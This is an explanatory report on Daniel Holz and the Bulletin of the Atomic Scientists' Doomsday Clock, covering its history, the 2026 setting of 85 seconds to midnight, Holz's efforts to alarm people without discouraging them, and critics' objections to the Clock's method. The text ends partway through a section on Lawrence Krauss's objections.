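# Daniel Holz on the Doomsday Clock: warning of catastrophe, the critics and the replies

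## What the Doomsday Clock is and what Daniel Holz does there

On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit publisher in Chicago, set its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, down from 89. That was the closest setting to midnight since the Clock began in 1947. Midnight stands for the destruction of civilization by human-made technologies, and the time remaining expresses a panel's judgment of how near that is. The panel is the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, chaired by Daniel Holz, a physicist at the University of Chicago. Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president and chief executive, moved the hand, and Holz explained the board's decision.

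That day, in the Bulletin's press release, Starkey's *Failure of Leadership* (2026), Holz added the rise of nationalistic autocracies to the nuclear, climatic, technological and biological dangers, arguing that tackling any of those dangers requires international trust. *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (UChicago News, 2026) quoted him on the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. Once it ended, he said, there would be "nothing preventing a runaway nuclear arms race".

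Holz is an astrophysicist. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* page, he works on general relativity in astrophysics and cosmology, and he belonged to the team that announced the first detection of gravitational waves in 2016. Other board members supply the expertise in warheads, climate and pathogens. At the university he also founded the Existential Risk Laboratory, which studies dangers that could end humanity or civilization, and he teaches a course called "Are We Doomed?". When Liron Shapira, host of the online show *Doom Debates*, interviewed him in February 2026, Holz said that he could speak for the Clock or give his own view, and that the two were distinct.

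### Origins

The Bulletin came out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of the project's scientists in Chicago tried to prevent the bombs from being used against cities. According to *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, from UChicago News, a group that included Leo Szilard and James Franck proposed in June 1945 that the United States demonstrate the weapon in an uninhabited area, and nearly 70 project employees later signed a petition against using it. Both efforts failed, and within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki the scientists formed the Bulletin to inform the public about what they had made.

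The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists began as a mimeographed newsletter. When it became a magazine in 1947, it needed a cover, and the editors asked Martyl Langsdorf, a landscape painter whose husband had worked on the Manhattan Project, to design one. She considered the symbol for uranium, then drew part of a clock face with the hand at seven minutes to midnight. According to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, she chose that time because "it seemed the right time on the page". She did not base it on an assessment of danger. Every later setting is a move from that starting point, so a setting has meaning only by comparison with other settings.

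The hand first moved in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, consulted colleagues and moved the Clock on the cover from seven minutes to midnight to three. He decided every move until he died in 1973, relying on the many scientists and policy experts he knew, and explained his thinking in the magazine. The Bulletin's board of directors then took over. In 2008 a vote split the board into a Governing Board and the present Science and Security Board, and the Science and Security Board has set the Clock ever since. Rachel Bronson, a former president of the Bulletin, left out the board of directors when she told The Walrus, in *The Doomsday Clock*, that the task had passed to the Science and Security Board when Rabinowitch died.

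### How the board reaches a time

The Science and Security Board has 18 members and meets twice a year. Its members in 2024 included the former California governor Jerry Brown, the retired air force general Robert Latiff, the microbiologist David Relman, the political scientist Scott Sagan and Susan Solomon, the chemist who explained the hole in the Antarctic ozone layer. Besides setting the Clock, members advise the magazine's editors, speak to the press for the Bulletin and look for new experts. As chair, Holz also sits on the Governing Board.

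A separate Board of Sponsors, which included eight Nobel laureates in 2026, advises on the Clock's setting but does not decide it. Robert Rosner, who chaired the Science and Security Board before Holz, is now a sponsor.

Holz told Shapira that the members work in separate groups by field, and that each group writes white papers on what it considers the main issues. The whole board then meets, and the groups present what has happened over the past year, what worries them and what they are tracking. Holz said the most frightening presentations in recent years have come from the biologists. One of their subjects was mirror life, which means organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Such organisms might multiply unchecked because nothing has evolved to consume them. Holz had not known of the idea a few years earlier, and the 2026 statement has a paragraph on it.

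After the presentations, the members ask whether the threats that could end civilization grew or shrank over the past year. They consult colleagues in other disciplines and the Board of Sponsors. They also compare the present with the Clock's whole history, so a judgment about one year can become a claim about the most dangerous moment since 1947. Then they talk until they agree on a time.

The Clock is set without a formula, a point critics have emphasized. Holz told Shapira that "there's no math involved", though he would like to make the process more formal. Bronson had told The Walrus in 2022 that many members run computer models in their own research, but that they set the Clock by judging whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years.

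The board announces the result in late January, with a written statement of its reasons. Bronson said that the Bulletin can move the hand at any time, but that it chose not to when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 because the board had already taken the rising tension into account. In January 2023 the board moved the hand by ten seconds and gave the war as the main reason.

### What a setting means

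Bell calls the Clock "a metaphor for the amount of danger that we're in" and a call to action. The Bulletin has never offered it as a forecast. When Rabinowitch moved the hand in 1949, the magazine told its readers, "We do not advise Americans that doomsday is near". It wanted them to be alarmed and ready for grave decisions. Holz told Shapira that the Clock "is not predictive" and that the board assesses the present level of risk. The eighty-five seconds therefore don't measure time, and the board has published no rule for converting them into a probability.

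Midnight has become harder to define. It originally meant a nuclear exchange, which has an obvious before and after. Bronson has conceded that climate change offers no such clear line. She defended the metaphor by pointing to tipping points, which a society could cross years before it felt the effects and from which it might never recover. Holz takes the Clock to be about the end of civilization, not necessarily extinction. He says some people may be left, but without electricity, telephones or functioning governments.

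### The settings since 1947

The Bulletin's timeline gives an explanation for each move of the hand. The table sets out the main ones.

| Year | Time to midnight | Previous setting | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | none | Langsdorf's cover design |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | American and Soviet tests of hydrogen bombs |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | Near-total halt in US–Soviet dialogue; American plans for missile defence in space |
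| 1988 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | US–Soviet treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles |
| 1990 | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | Fall of the Berlin Wall and of Soviet-backed governments in Eastern Europe |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | 10 minutes | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START); most missiles and bombers off hair-trigger alert |
| 1998 | 9 minutes | 14 minutes | Nuclear tests by India and Pakistan |
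| 2007 | 5 minutes | 7 minutes | North Korea's nuclear test; Iran's ambitions; climate change, for the first time |
| 2010 | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | US–Russian talks on a successor to START; Copenhagen climate conference |
| 2015 | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | Unchecked climate change; modernization of oversized nuclear arsenals |
| 2017 | 2½ minutes | 3 minutes | Threat of a new arms race; President Trump's remarks on nuclear weapons; his administration's doubts about climate science |
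| 2018 | 2 minutes | 2½ minutes | Breakdown of order among nuclear powers; inaction on climate; misuse of information technology |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | 2 minutes | Nuclear and climate dangers, with information warfare weakening society's response; leaders' rejection of arms-control negotiations |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | 100 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | 90 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course despite clear signs of danger |
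| 2026 | 85 seconds | 89 seconds | Great-power rivalry and the collapse of international cooperation |

The hand has moved 27 times, eight of them away from midnight. Most of those eight moves were due to agreements between the nuclear powers. The largest came in the December 1991 issue, whose editorial the Bulletin republished as *A new era* (2023). The directors argued at length over how far back to move the hand, and chose a time outside the part of the dial that Langsdorf had drawn. Every move since 2010 has been toward midnight.

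The 2007 setting changed what the Clock measures. In their statement, which Resilience reprinted as *5 minutes to midnight* (2007), the directors judged the dangers of climate change "nearly as dire" as those of nuclear weapons. They also considered the life sciences and other emerging technologies. Benios (2007), in *Data Points, April 2007*, recorded this as the first time climate had been part of the decision, and Bronson, writing for the Kroc Institute (2023), singled out the 2007 move as different from the others. Earlier settings had not been based purely on nuclear dangers, however. *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes* (2007) lists terrorism, nationalistic wars and the widening gulf between rich and poor nations among the reasons for the 1980 setting.

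Recalling the 2017 decision, Bronson told The Walrus that the Iran nuclear agreement and the Paris climate accord had made moving the Clock back look possible. Then, in her account, Donald Trump won the presidency and took the United States out of both. She mixes up the sequence, since both withdrawals came after the board set the Clock in January 2017. At the time, the board had Trump's election and his statements to consider.

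The early moves mostly followed specific events, such as a bomb test or a treaty, but several recent ones rest on a general failure of governments to act. The moves have also become much smaller. India's and Pakistan's tests helped to move the hand five minutes in 1998, while the three moves since 2020 add up to 15 seconds. With so little of the dial left, the board has had to explain what such small moves mean, and in 2025 it wrote that even one second should count as a sign of extreme danger.

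### The 2026 setting and what comes next

The board gave its reasons in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), and blamed a "failure of leadership". It cited three conflicts in 2025 that involved nuclear powers and could have escalated: the war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June. Its other nuclear concerns were China's growing arsenal, the modernization of delivery systems in three countries, American plans for space-based interceptors and the expiry of New START. On climate, it cited record carbon dioxide, at 150 percent of the preindustrial level, and the Trump administration's campaign against renewable energy. The biological dangers it listed were mirror life, pathogens designed with the help of AI, state weapons programmes and the decay of public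 health capacity in the United States. On AI, it also objected to military use, the loosening of American safety policy and the technology's part in spreading disinformation. The board raised autocracy throughout the statement. It did not call autocracy an existential threat in itself, but argued that it makes all the other dangers harder to reverse.

New START expired on 5 February, nine days after the announcement. The talks that produced the treaty had been one of the reasons for moving the hand back in 2010. Holz told Shapira the following week that the lapse was among the most consequential events of recent times and that most people had not noticed it.

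The board can move the hand between announcements but has not done so in 2026. The web page for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026) issue still showed 85 seconds to midnight. Talker News reported in *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026) that the next announcement would be in January 2027.

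## How Holz tries to alarm people without making them give up

Holz was troubled that most people had not noticed the end of New START, because he thinks indifference is itself dangerous. He told Shapira that during the Cold War people knew the situation was bad and took it seriously, which helped. If the danger is just as great but everyone thinks there is no problem, somebody is more likely to miscalculate or stumble into a war.

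He had made the same argument in Frazier, Holz and Patja's *Daniel Holz on X-Risk and the Doomsday Clock* (2024), a podcast for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. He gave two reasons why people seem "relatively blasé". Many are too young to have lived with a daily fear of nuclear war. Others, some of them well informed, believe that their side won the Cold War, that deterrence works and that the worst is over. Holz used to open some public lectures by asking who was worried about nuclear Armageddon. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Are we doomed?*, only people who had been alive during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 ever raised their hands.

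Holz argues that public fear makes war less likely by pushing governments to take precautions. In More To The Story's *Is AI Pushing Us Closer to Nuclear Disaster?* (2025), an interview with Al Letson for the investigative programme Reveal, he recalled that after the Cuban missile crisis American and Soviet generals kept talking even when their leaders' rhetoric was terrible. But the crisis also counts against him, because it suggests that fear can't replace the safeguards it may lead governments to build. By his own account, Kennedy and Khrushchev were both determined not to end civilization over Cuba, and mistakes and misunderstandings still brought them close to doing so several times.

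### Why he calls the Clock a symbol of hope

Holz told Letson that he was "genuinely terrified", partly because most other people were not. Later in the interview he called the Clock "a symbol of hope" and admitted that it takes him a while to convince people of this.

Holz argues that people can prevent the likelier catastrophes because people would cause them. A wandering black hole could also destroy the Earth, but Holz, who studies black holes, considers the odds too low to spend much time on. He also points out that the board and its predecessors have moved the hands back before. He told CBS News in *Doomsday Clock is closest its ever been to human extinction* that working on the Clock is "a fundamentally optimistic endeavor", since there would be no point in doing it if the board thought the situation was hopeless. In a 2025 interview for the podcast The Shape of the World, he said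 that "there is a path away from doom" and that he hoped people would take it.

A clock suits this argument. Holz told Letson that civilization has never ended before, so nobody can point to the last time and say "we don't want to do that again". The risk stays abstract unless a symbol makes people feel it. A clock near midnight suggests a countdown to launch, but its hands can also move back. In January 2025 the board announced that "every second of delay in reversing course increases the probability of global disaster". The warning is frightening, but it implies that governments can still reverse course.

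Some of the dangers are easier to reverse than others. Holz told Frazier that action now will not undo the warming already under way, and that the climate is as hospitable today as it will ever be in our lifetimes. Governments can only keep the climate from getting much worse. They could reduce nuclear arsenals far more quickly, yet Holz finds almost all the signs on nuclear weapons discouraging. He is more encouraged about climate, because solar power has become so cheap that even people acting in their short-term self-interest have reason to choose it.

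Holz does not always balance alarm with hope. Frazier asked him whether the board wanted to provoke "a little bit of healthy panic". Holz explained the Bulletin's history and purpose but did not address the question of panic. He ended by saying that nobody who studies nuclear risk thinks it will all be fine and that "everyone is terrified". Frazier replied that he would sleep less well that night, then closed the programme.

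### What he asks people to do

When Shapira asked what viewers should do, Holz said he always struggled with that question. He asked them to inform themselves and talk to neighbours, friends and family, so that people share a picture of the world based on facts. He also asked them to vote and contact their representatives, who in his view almost never get calls about nuclear war or AI.

He said voters should demand a renewed New START, no return to explosive nuclear testing, basic preparation for pandemics and a shift from fossil fuels to renewable energy. He told Letson they should also demand a change to the American policy of launch on warning, under which a president would have seven to nine minutes after an alert to decide whether to fire. He told CBS News that he hoped public awareness would "trickle up" to leaders.

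The rest of his advice depends on who is listening. Artists can make art about the risks, and lawyers can work on the legal questions they raise. Holz said he was tempted himself to study black holes and ignore everything else. He wants people to carry the knowledge "not as a burden, but as an inspiration to make a difference".

Psychologists define efficacy as the belief that an action would reduce a threat and that one can take it. Holz's advice easily meets the second condition, since almost anyone can call a representative, but it is much harder to believe that the call will make nuclear war less likely. He told Shapira that these problems are "not insurmountable" if everyone contributes, but a listener cannot know whether everyone else will.

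### "Are We Doomed?"

Holz faces the same difficulty as a teacher. He and the sociologist James Evans first taught "Are We Doomed?" online in spring 2021, to more than 75 undergraduates. They had planned the course before COVID-19 appeared and had to rush to add material on the pandemic. Holz told University of Chicago Magazine that a big challenge was "to inform people without leaving them despondent". According to Newswise, he said that he and Evans had started without an agenda, and that people were looking for "some structure in which to think about the end of civilization".

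Holz started the course partly for personal reasons. He told the writer Rivka Galchen that after a run of discoveries about black holes and gravitational waves, he fell into "a postpartum depression of sorts" and wanted to do something that felt relevant.

The syllabus for the 2024 course, Holz and Evans's *Are We Doomed?* (2024), covered the Doomsday Clock and nuclear annihilation in the first session, when Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, was the guest. The reading included the board's 2023 statement and an article on how a nuclear war would kill almost everyone. In later weeks students read climate science, watched *Dr. Strangelove* and *Wall-E*, and questioned a visiting expert each week. One was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning who now warns about it. Galchen, who attended, reported that the class laughed when a student asked about safeguards on AI and Hinton,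 who was 76, replied, "My advice is to be seventy-six."

For the 2021 final project, students had to make "one modest object that belongs to this future world". One project was a recipe for clean water. UChicago News described others: a portfolio of doomsday bunkers, a doom-themed version of the children's book *Goodnight Moon* and, in 2024, a board game in which players survive disasters to become a space-faring civilization. University of Chicago Magazine took the 2021 projects as a sign that many students had left the course hopeful. The projects are weak evidence of this, because the students had chosen the subject and nobody seems to have compared their outlook before and after the course.

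Audrey Scott, who took the course in 2024, thought grief was the wrong response to these dangers because finishing the grieving process would mean accepting the outcome. She also thought the anger and bargaining along the way were useful. Seeing other people take the questions seriously had made her feel less alone. Holz agreed that people should not let the darkness overwhelm them, "because it doesn't lead to action". When asked whether humanity is doomed, he said his answer varies.

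Holz told Frazier that he founded the Existential Risk Laboratory because worried students kept asking how they could work on these dangers and he had only vague answers. In its summer fellowships, students develop their own research projects with a mentor, usually a faculty member. He said fellows might go on to work in AI safety or political science, or to develop faster tests for pandemics. A student in Chicago can therefore get months of company, information and practical help, while most people who hear about the Clock get a news report once a year.

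### What the 2026 statement asks of its readers

Holz's advice to individuals is his own. The board made four proposals in the 2026 statement by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, all directed at governments or legislators.

| Proposed action | Who would have to take it | What an ordinary reader can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Resume US–Russian talks on limiting arsenals; avoid destabilizing missile defences; keep the moratorium on explosive nuclear tests | The United States and Russia; for the last two, all nuclear-armed states | Little, and only through elections and lobbying |
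| Prevent the creation of mirror life; make it less likely that AI will help to create biological threats | Governments, through treaties and national regulation | Little for most people; more for biologists and AI developers, who can refuse such work |
| Reject President Trump's "war on renewable energy" and fund incentives and investment | The US Congress | Most for Americans, who elect Congress |
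| Negotiate guidelines on military AI, particularly in nuclear command and control | The United States, Russia and China | Little, and only through elections and lobbying |

The statement partly follows Holz's pattern. After a long account of the dangers, the board wrote that many actions "could pull humanity back from the brink", and the four it chose are practical. But the statement gives ordinary readers only one instruction. Near the end, after calling on national leaders to act, the board wrote "Citizens must insist they do so" without explaining how.

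Many readers have little power to insist on these steps. More than half of the visitors to the Bulletin's website come from outside the United States, and most of those visitors cannot vote for Congress. Two of the proposals need Russia's cooperation, and one also needs China's. The board itself argued that the trend towards autocracy makes leaders less accountable. It might reply that only governments can take these steps, and that a list of household tips would mislead people about who has the power. It could still have included Holz's advice about calling representatives and using one's profession.

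### Whether a clock makes catastrophe seem inevitable

Some of the board's critics share its fears. Tom Vaughan, then a doctoral student in international politics at Aberystwyth University, considered the news on climate change dire and wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. But in *The Doomsday Clock Robs Us of Political Agency. Apocalypse Is Not Inevitable*, Vaughan (2020) objected to the symbol because "sooner or later, all clocks strike twelve." He argued that a countdown to midnight makes catastrophe look inescapable and leaves people feeling that they can't control their fate. He also cited the nuclear scholar Benoît Pelopidas, who had linked the Clock to an early Cold War belief that more and more states would inevitably acquire nuclear weapons. Proliferation has been slower than people then predicted.

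Holz and Vaughan both think that people created these threats and that political action can remove them. Holz answers the charge of fatalism by saying that this clock, unlike an ordinary one, can move backwards. Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president, made a similar point in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (January 2026). She said that people can still put things right as long as the hand is short of midnight.

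The reply works only for people who know the Clock's history. The board last moved the hands back in 2010, when a student who was 20 in 2026 was about four. Anyone who has followed the announcements only since then has seen the hands stay put or move towards midnight, as Vaughan describes. However, Vaughan offered no evidence about how audiences understand the image, and when Holz calls it hopeful, he is describing what he intends.

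### Dread

Bronson told Esquire Singapore, for *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, that some people sent the Bulletin messages beginning "You're scaring my kids!" Others thanked it for acknowledging that things were not going well. She said the aim was to get people involved, because that would turn the Clock back.

The most serious report comes from Adam Mount, then at the Federation of American Scientists. Vaidyanathan (2022), in *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight*, an essay that the Bulletin itself published, recounts a tweet in which Mount mentioned having to write to citizens with suicidal thoughts who believed the world was on the brink of nuclear war. Vaidyanathan, a research assistant to the board member Scott Sagan, was writing a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when people had plenty of reasons besides the Clock to fear a nuclear war. He did not report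 that the Clock had caused anyone's despair. But the Clock reaches people in that state too, and he urged the Bulletin to be careful about becoming a scaremonger.

In June 2026, Salon published an interview with John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor in chief, titled *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that*. The interviewer said he had walked around with a "dark pit" in his stomach on the day in April when Trump said that an entire civilization would disappear, and he asked how readers should deal with such anxiety. Mecklin replied that the state of the world didn't affect him mentally, that he saw it as a challenge, and that to stop caring would let "the warmongers and the climate deniers win". "It is fixable," he said, and gave the example of 1991 and 1992, when American and Russian leaders took thousands of nuclear weapons out of service without long treaty negotiations.

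The example supports the claim that the danger is reversible well, but Mecklin's answer is weaker as advice to an anxious reader. He had just said that he had the best job in the world because he went to work every day to try to save it, and his readers don't have that job. He also attributed the progress of the early 1990s to wiser leaders and concluded that the world needs new ones. He thought the public could push politicians to act, as it had before, but that the groups campaigning against nuclear weapons were not moving many people.

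### Numbness and the shrinking scale

Other people have stopped reacting. The journalist who interviewed Bell for 404 Media had watched the announcement for a decade and said he felt "numb and cynical". He had police violence and the power of technology companies on his mind, and wondered whether nuclear weapons, like the Clock, had become a nostalgic fear. He was less sure after listing the new weapons programmes and the treaty about to lapse.

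Joseph Cirincione, a former president of the Ploughshares Fund, which finances work against nuclear weapons, shared part of this concern. The day before the 2026 announcement, he told 404 Media that with the hand so near midnight "you're afraid the metric loses its power". He asked what it would mean to go from 89 seconds to 75. Vaughan had written in 2020 that the move from minutes to seconds suggested the board had run out of space.

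The geometry of the clock face supports them. A minute hand turns a tenth of a degree each second, so the four-second move of 2026 was less than half a degree, compared with 42 degrees for the seven-minute move of 1991. Shapira set the replica of the Clock in his studio to five minutes to midnight, because 85 seconds would have looked like midnight from a distance.

Bell offered no solution to this problem. When asked how close the hand could get before the metaphor stopped working, she said, "I hope we never have to find out," and added that "every metaphorical second counts". She argued that people respond to the Clock, and that a written statement from a group of scientists would not have the same global reach. She also said that traffic to the Bulletin's website was rising. Cirincione wanted to keep the Clock too, because he thought its setting accurately reflected the nuclear danger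 and none of the alternatives people had tried had caught on nearly as well.

Mecklin made the argument from reach more forcefully. He told Salon that the Clock is a way to explain existential risk to between the high tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of people. "What else you got that reaches that many ..." he asked. That is a strong answer to the charge that nobody cares, but it doesn't settle the complaint about numbness, since people who read the headline every January can feel less each time.

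### From fear to action

The Clock is a fear appeal, a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. Such a message can reach and frighten many people yet still discourage them from acting. Vaidyanathan pointed to images of floods, which can make climate change more salient to people while leaving them feeling less able to do anything about it.

Results from health campaigns may be a poor guide here. A smoker who sees a warning about lung cancer can stop smoking and get most of the benefit. Someone frightened of nuclear war cannot lower the risk alone, shares any benefit with everyone else, and will never know whether a letter to Congress helped. AI poses a further problem because experts disagree about both the danger and the remedy. Vaidyanathan thought individuals had more room to act on climate, through what they buy and how they vote. On nuclear weapons, he suggested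 supporting candidates who favour arms control and lobbying representatives. He credited the Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s, a mass movement against the arms race, with some significant successes, but called the link between public action and nuclear risk "challenging".

The Bulletin's history is a reason not to rely on information alone. Holz told Letson that its founders believed people would make the right choices if they were informed. The magazine was covering climate change by the 1970s, but scientists left it out of the Clock's setting because they assumed governments would deal with such an obvious problem. By 2007, people had had the information for three decades and done too little with it. It was no longer clear that governments would act, and the board added climate change to the Clock's setting.

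In 2022, Vaidyanathan asked the Bulletin to study systematically how the Clock affects the public's view of nuclear risk. A useful test would be to show some people the board's statement with the Clock and others the same statement without it, then compare how worried they are, whether they think they can help, and how many contact a representative. Repeating the test with Holz's list of things to do would show whether his advice makes a difference.

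## Is the Clock unscientific or political?

Even if the Clock prompted people to act, critics could still question its accuracy. Some say the setting measures nothing. Others say it combines dangers too different to measure on one scale, or that it reflects the politics of the people who choose it.

### What the setting measures

In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker called the Clock a political stunt that followed no objective indicator of security. He noted that the hand stood farther from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in the much calmer 2007. In a newspaper essay adapted from the book, he made a broader argument that applies to the Clock, though the essay does not mention it. Because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the disasters, he argued, an expert's probability for a very rare one is a "readout of the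 assessor's subjective confidence". He thought such estimates tend to be too high, partly because people take prophets of doom more seriously than those who give measured assessments.

In *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, a January 2016 Scientific American blog post, a sceptical journalist concluded that the Clock really measures how worried the board's members are. John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, would not say exactly how the board chose the time, "because that's the policy", but confirmed that it used no equation. He said he understood why people wanted to treat the setting as "an actual calculation".

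Some critics read the Clock as a numerical measure of danger. When the board kept it at 90 seconds to midnight in 2024, a writer for UnHerd took the 1998 move, from 14 minutes to 9, to mean that the world had become over a third more dangerous. The same calculation would make the world about 92 percent more dangerous after the change from 17 minutes in 1991 to 85 seconds in 2026. Dividing the first time by the second would instead make it twelve times as dangerous. The Bulletin endorses neither calculation, but it has offered no rule of its own for converting the Clock's time into a level of danger.

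Bronson replied that Pinker should familiarize himself with the "painstaking and serious process" that decides the time. Vaidyanathan, who coached Stanford's undergraduate team for an ethics competition, answered her in a 2022 Bulletin essay. The team's six students had each spent several hours in the Bulletin's archives without finding out how the process worked. They accepted that the board had thought carefully, but they could not tell how many seconds the Trump administration had added to the danger or the Biden administration had taken away. Sarah Yribarren, the captain, said the board seemed to have worked out the general vibe and "put a number for the vibe". She wanted a codebook that showed how the board converted events into seconds.

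Vaidyanathan argued with the team for hours in the board's defence. He thought nuclear risk was extremely hard to represent, and when he tried to find a better metaphor, he came up with a game of Russian roulette crossed with a Mexican standoff, with eight to ten players and spare gun parts on the floor. But he came to think that a more open process could let seconds stand for probabilities. He asked Yribarren where she would set the Clock, which then stood at 100 seconds to midnight. She laughed and suggested four minutes. One student's guess proves little, but it shows that an informed reader can study the board's reasons and still disagree widely with its setting.

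Bronson's answer therefore doesn't address the students' complaint, because a panel can deliberate carefully and still produce a number that outsiders can't check. Holz has since publicly described the steps in setting the Clock, from the white papers to the final discussion, but not how much each event counts.

The Bulletin also compares its work to medicine. Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin until 2015, wrote in *The Doomsday Clockwork* (2017) that the board is "a bit like a doctor making a diagnosis". Benedict explained that members look at data such as warhead numbers, carbon dioxide levels and ocean acidity, as a doctor reads lab tests. They then consider things that are harder to measure, such as whether governments keep their agreements, and judge what could happen if the dangers go untreated.

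This is a fair defence of expert judgment, since doctors also work without a single formula. But doctors see many patients and learn which of them recover. The board is judging one world, which has never suffered the kind of catastrophe the Clock warns of, so it can't learn from its mistakes in the same way. Like doctors giving second opinions, each member could write down a time before the discussion. If the board published the range, outsiders would at least know how closely the experts agreed.

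### Holz's doomsday equation

Holz concedes that the board uses no mathematics, but he told Shapira that he was working on a "doomsday equation" that might one day help the board set the Clock. It would list the dangers, give each a starting probability and specify how they affect one another. Shapira suggested that the Bulletin publish a table translating the Clock into probabilities, and Holz said he loved the idea.

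Shapira also asked Holz for his P(doom), his estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Holz defined catastrophe as the end of civilization, from any cause, within roughly a century. He gave a range of possible values, with the most likely around 30 or 40 percent, "maybe up to fifty". He would be shocked if the real figure were below 20 percent, and he does not think it is 99 percent. The board has not adopted his estimate.

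Pinker would call this another readout of subjective confidence, and Holz would have little reason to object. He told Shapira that historical statistics cannot supply the answer because civilization has not ended before. The estimate has to be Bayesian, meaning it starts from a stated degree of belief and changes with the evidence. But Pinker thinks the mathematics of extreme events is "of little help in calibrating the risk", while Holz thinks the extrapolation can be "extremely informed". An equation would still rest on opinions, but it would list them separately, so a critic could reject a particular number and see how much the total changed.

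Based on his work so far, Holz says "the interaction terms are critical". The estimate for each danger alone sounds reasonable, but even mild links between the dangers change the result radically. He has not given the figures behind this remark, so the numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that civilization faces four independent dangers, each with a 5 percent chance of destroying it. The chance of escaping all four is 0.95⁴, or 81.5 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is 18.5 percent. Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that international cooperation fails, and that its failure raises each danger to 15 percent. If cooperation fails, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 47.8 percent, compared with 18.5 percent if it holds. The overall chance of catastrophe is the average of the two, 33.2 percent.

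| Case | Chance of each danger | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation holds | 5% | 18.5% |
| Cooperation fails | 15% | 47.8% |
| Even chance of either | 10% on average | 33.2% |
| Four independent dangers, for comparison | 10% | 34.4% |

The total rises because the individual risks rise, not because they have become correlated. The last row of the table shows that four independent risks of 10 percent give a slightly higher total. Correlation lowers the total a little because more of the catastrophes fall in the same bad future, where civilization can still end only once.

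The example supports Holz against anyone who estimates each danger as if the rest of the world would stay calm. But Holz could count a collapse of cooperation twice if he adds a separate term for it, because an expert who puts the risk of nuclear war at 10 percent may already have allowed for it. The arithmetic also can't show whether a breakdown in cooperation would triple the risks.

### "The most dangerous moment ever"

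Holz told Shapira that, in the board's assessment, this is "the most dangerous moment ever in the history of the clock". The board had made a similar claim in 2020. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in its timeline entry for that year, calls the international security situation more dangerous than "even at the height of the Cold War".

The Cuban missile crisis is the hardest test of such claims. On 24 October 1962 the chemist Harrison Brown began a guest editorial for the Bulletin on a plane to Washington, unsure whether anyone would publish it. "Midnight is upon us," he wrote, according to a Guardian passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe*. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the crisis. Rabinowitch next moved the hand in 1963, setting it back to twelve minutes to midnight.

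Benedict explained that the hand did not move because too little was known during the crisis about the standoff or how it would end. Afterwards the two governments set up a direct line between their leaders and signed a treaty that ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere. An article in UnHerd (2020) accepted part of this defence. The crisis ended within days, too quickly for the Clock to be moved, and the Bulletin could not have known that a Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was arguing against starting a war. Rabinowitch had also written that the Clock was meant to show "basic changes in the level of continuous danger", not the ups and downs of international politics.

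That is a good reason for not moving the hand in 1962, but it limits what the board can claim now. If the Clock does not register crises, then a setting of 85 seconds to midnight cannot show that today is more dangerous than the worst days of October 1962. At most, it could show that the underlying danger is greater than ever.

Yearly judgments of whether things have got better or worse do not establish that the world is more dangerous in 2026 than it was in 1984. Every move since 2010 has been toward midnight, so if the board judged each year correctly, the world is more dangerous than it was in 2010. But the danger fell sharply between 1984 and 2026, so the board would need to know how much safer the world had become by 1991, and whether it has since lost all of that gain. The sizes of the moves might show this, but different people chose them over the decades, without a fixed unit, and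 began to count climate change along the way.

Holz's own estimates make the claim harder to defend. He told Shapira that fifty-fifty was "an optimistic view" of the odds of getting through the Cold War. A 50 percent chance of disaster spread evenly over the years from 1947 to 1991 comes to about 1.6 percent a year. Spread over the next century, a 35 percent chance comes to about 0.4 percent a year, and a 50 percent chance to 0.7 percent. If his figures are taken literally, an average year of the Cold War was more than twice as dangerous as an average year of the century ahead. He gave these rough figures in conversation, and he could reply that most of the coming danger falls in the next few decades. But at the Cold War rate, the total risk would reach the full 35 percent in about 27 years.

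He has better arguments, which do not depend on the Clock's past settings and which a critic can examine one at a time. The United States, Russia and China are entering a three-way arms race in which, he says, parity is impossible. The treaties that followed the Cold War's close calls have lapsed, few people are paying attention, and the biologists on the board describe dangers that nobody faced in 1962. But by his own count, the world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from more than 70,000 weapons to about 13,000.

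### Different dangers on one dial

The physicist Lawrence Krauss chaired the Board of Sponsors from 2009 to 2018. In January 2020, on the day the hand moved to 100 seconds to midnight, he published an article in The Wall Street Journal calling on the Bulletin to retire the Clock. *Why Lawrence Krausse Is Wrong On The "Doomsday Clock"* (2020), a blogger's rebuttal, quotes it at length. Krauss argued that the dangers now on the Clock are "different in kind" because nuclear weapons could end civilization in a day, while climate change will do its damage over a long period and unevenly across the globe.

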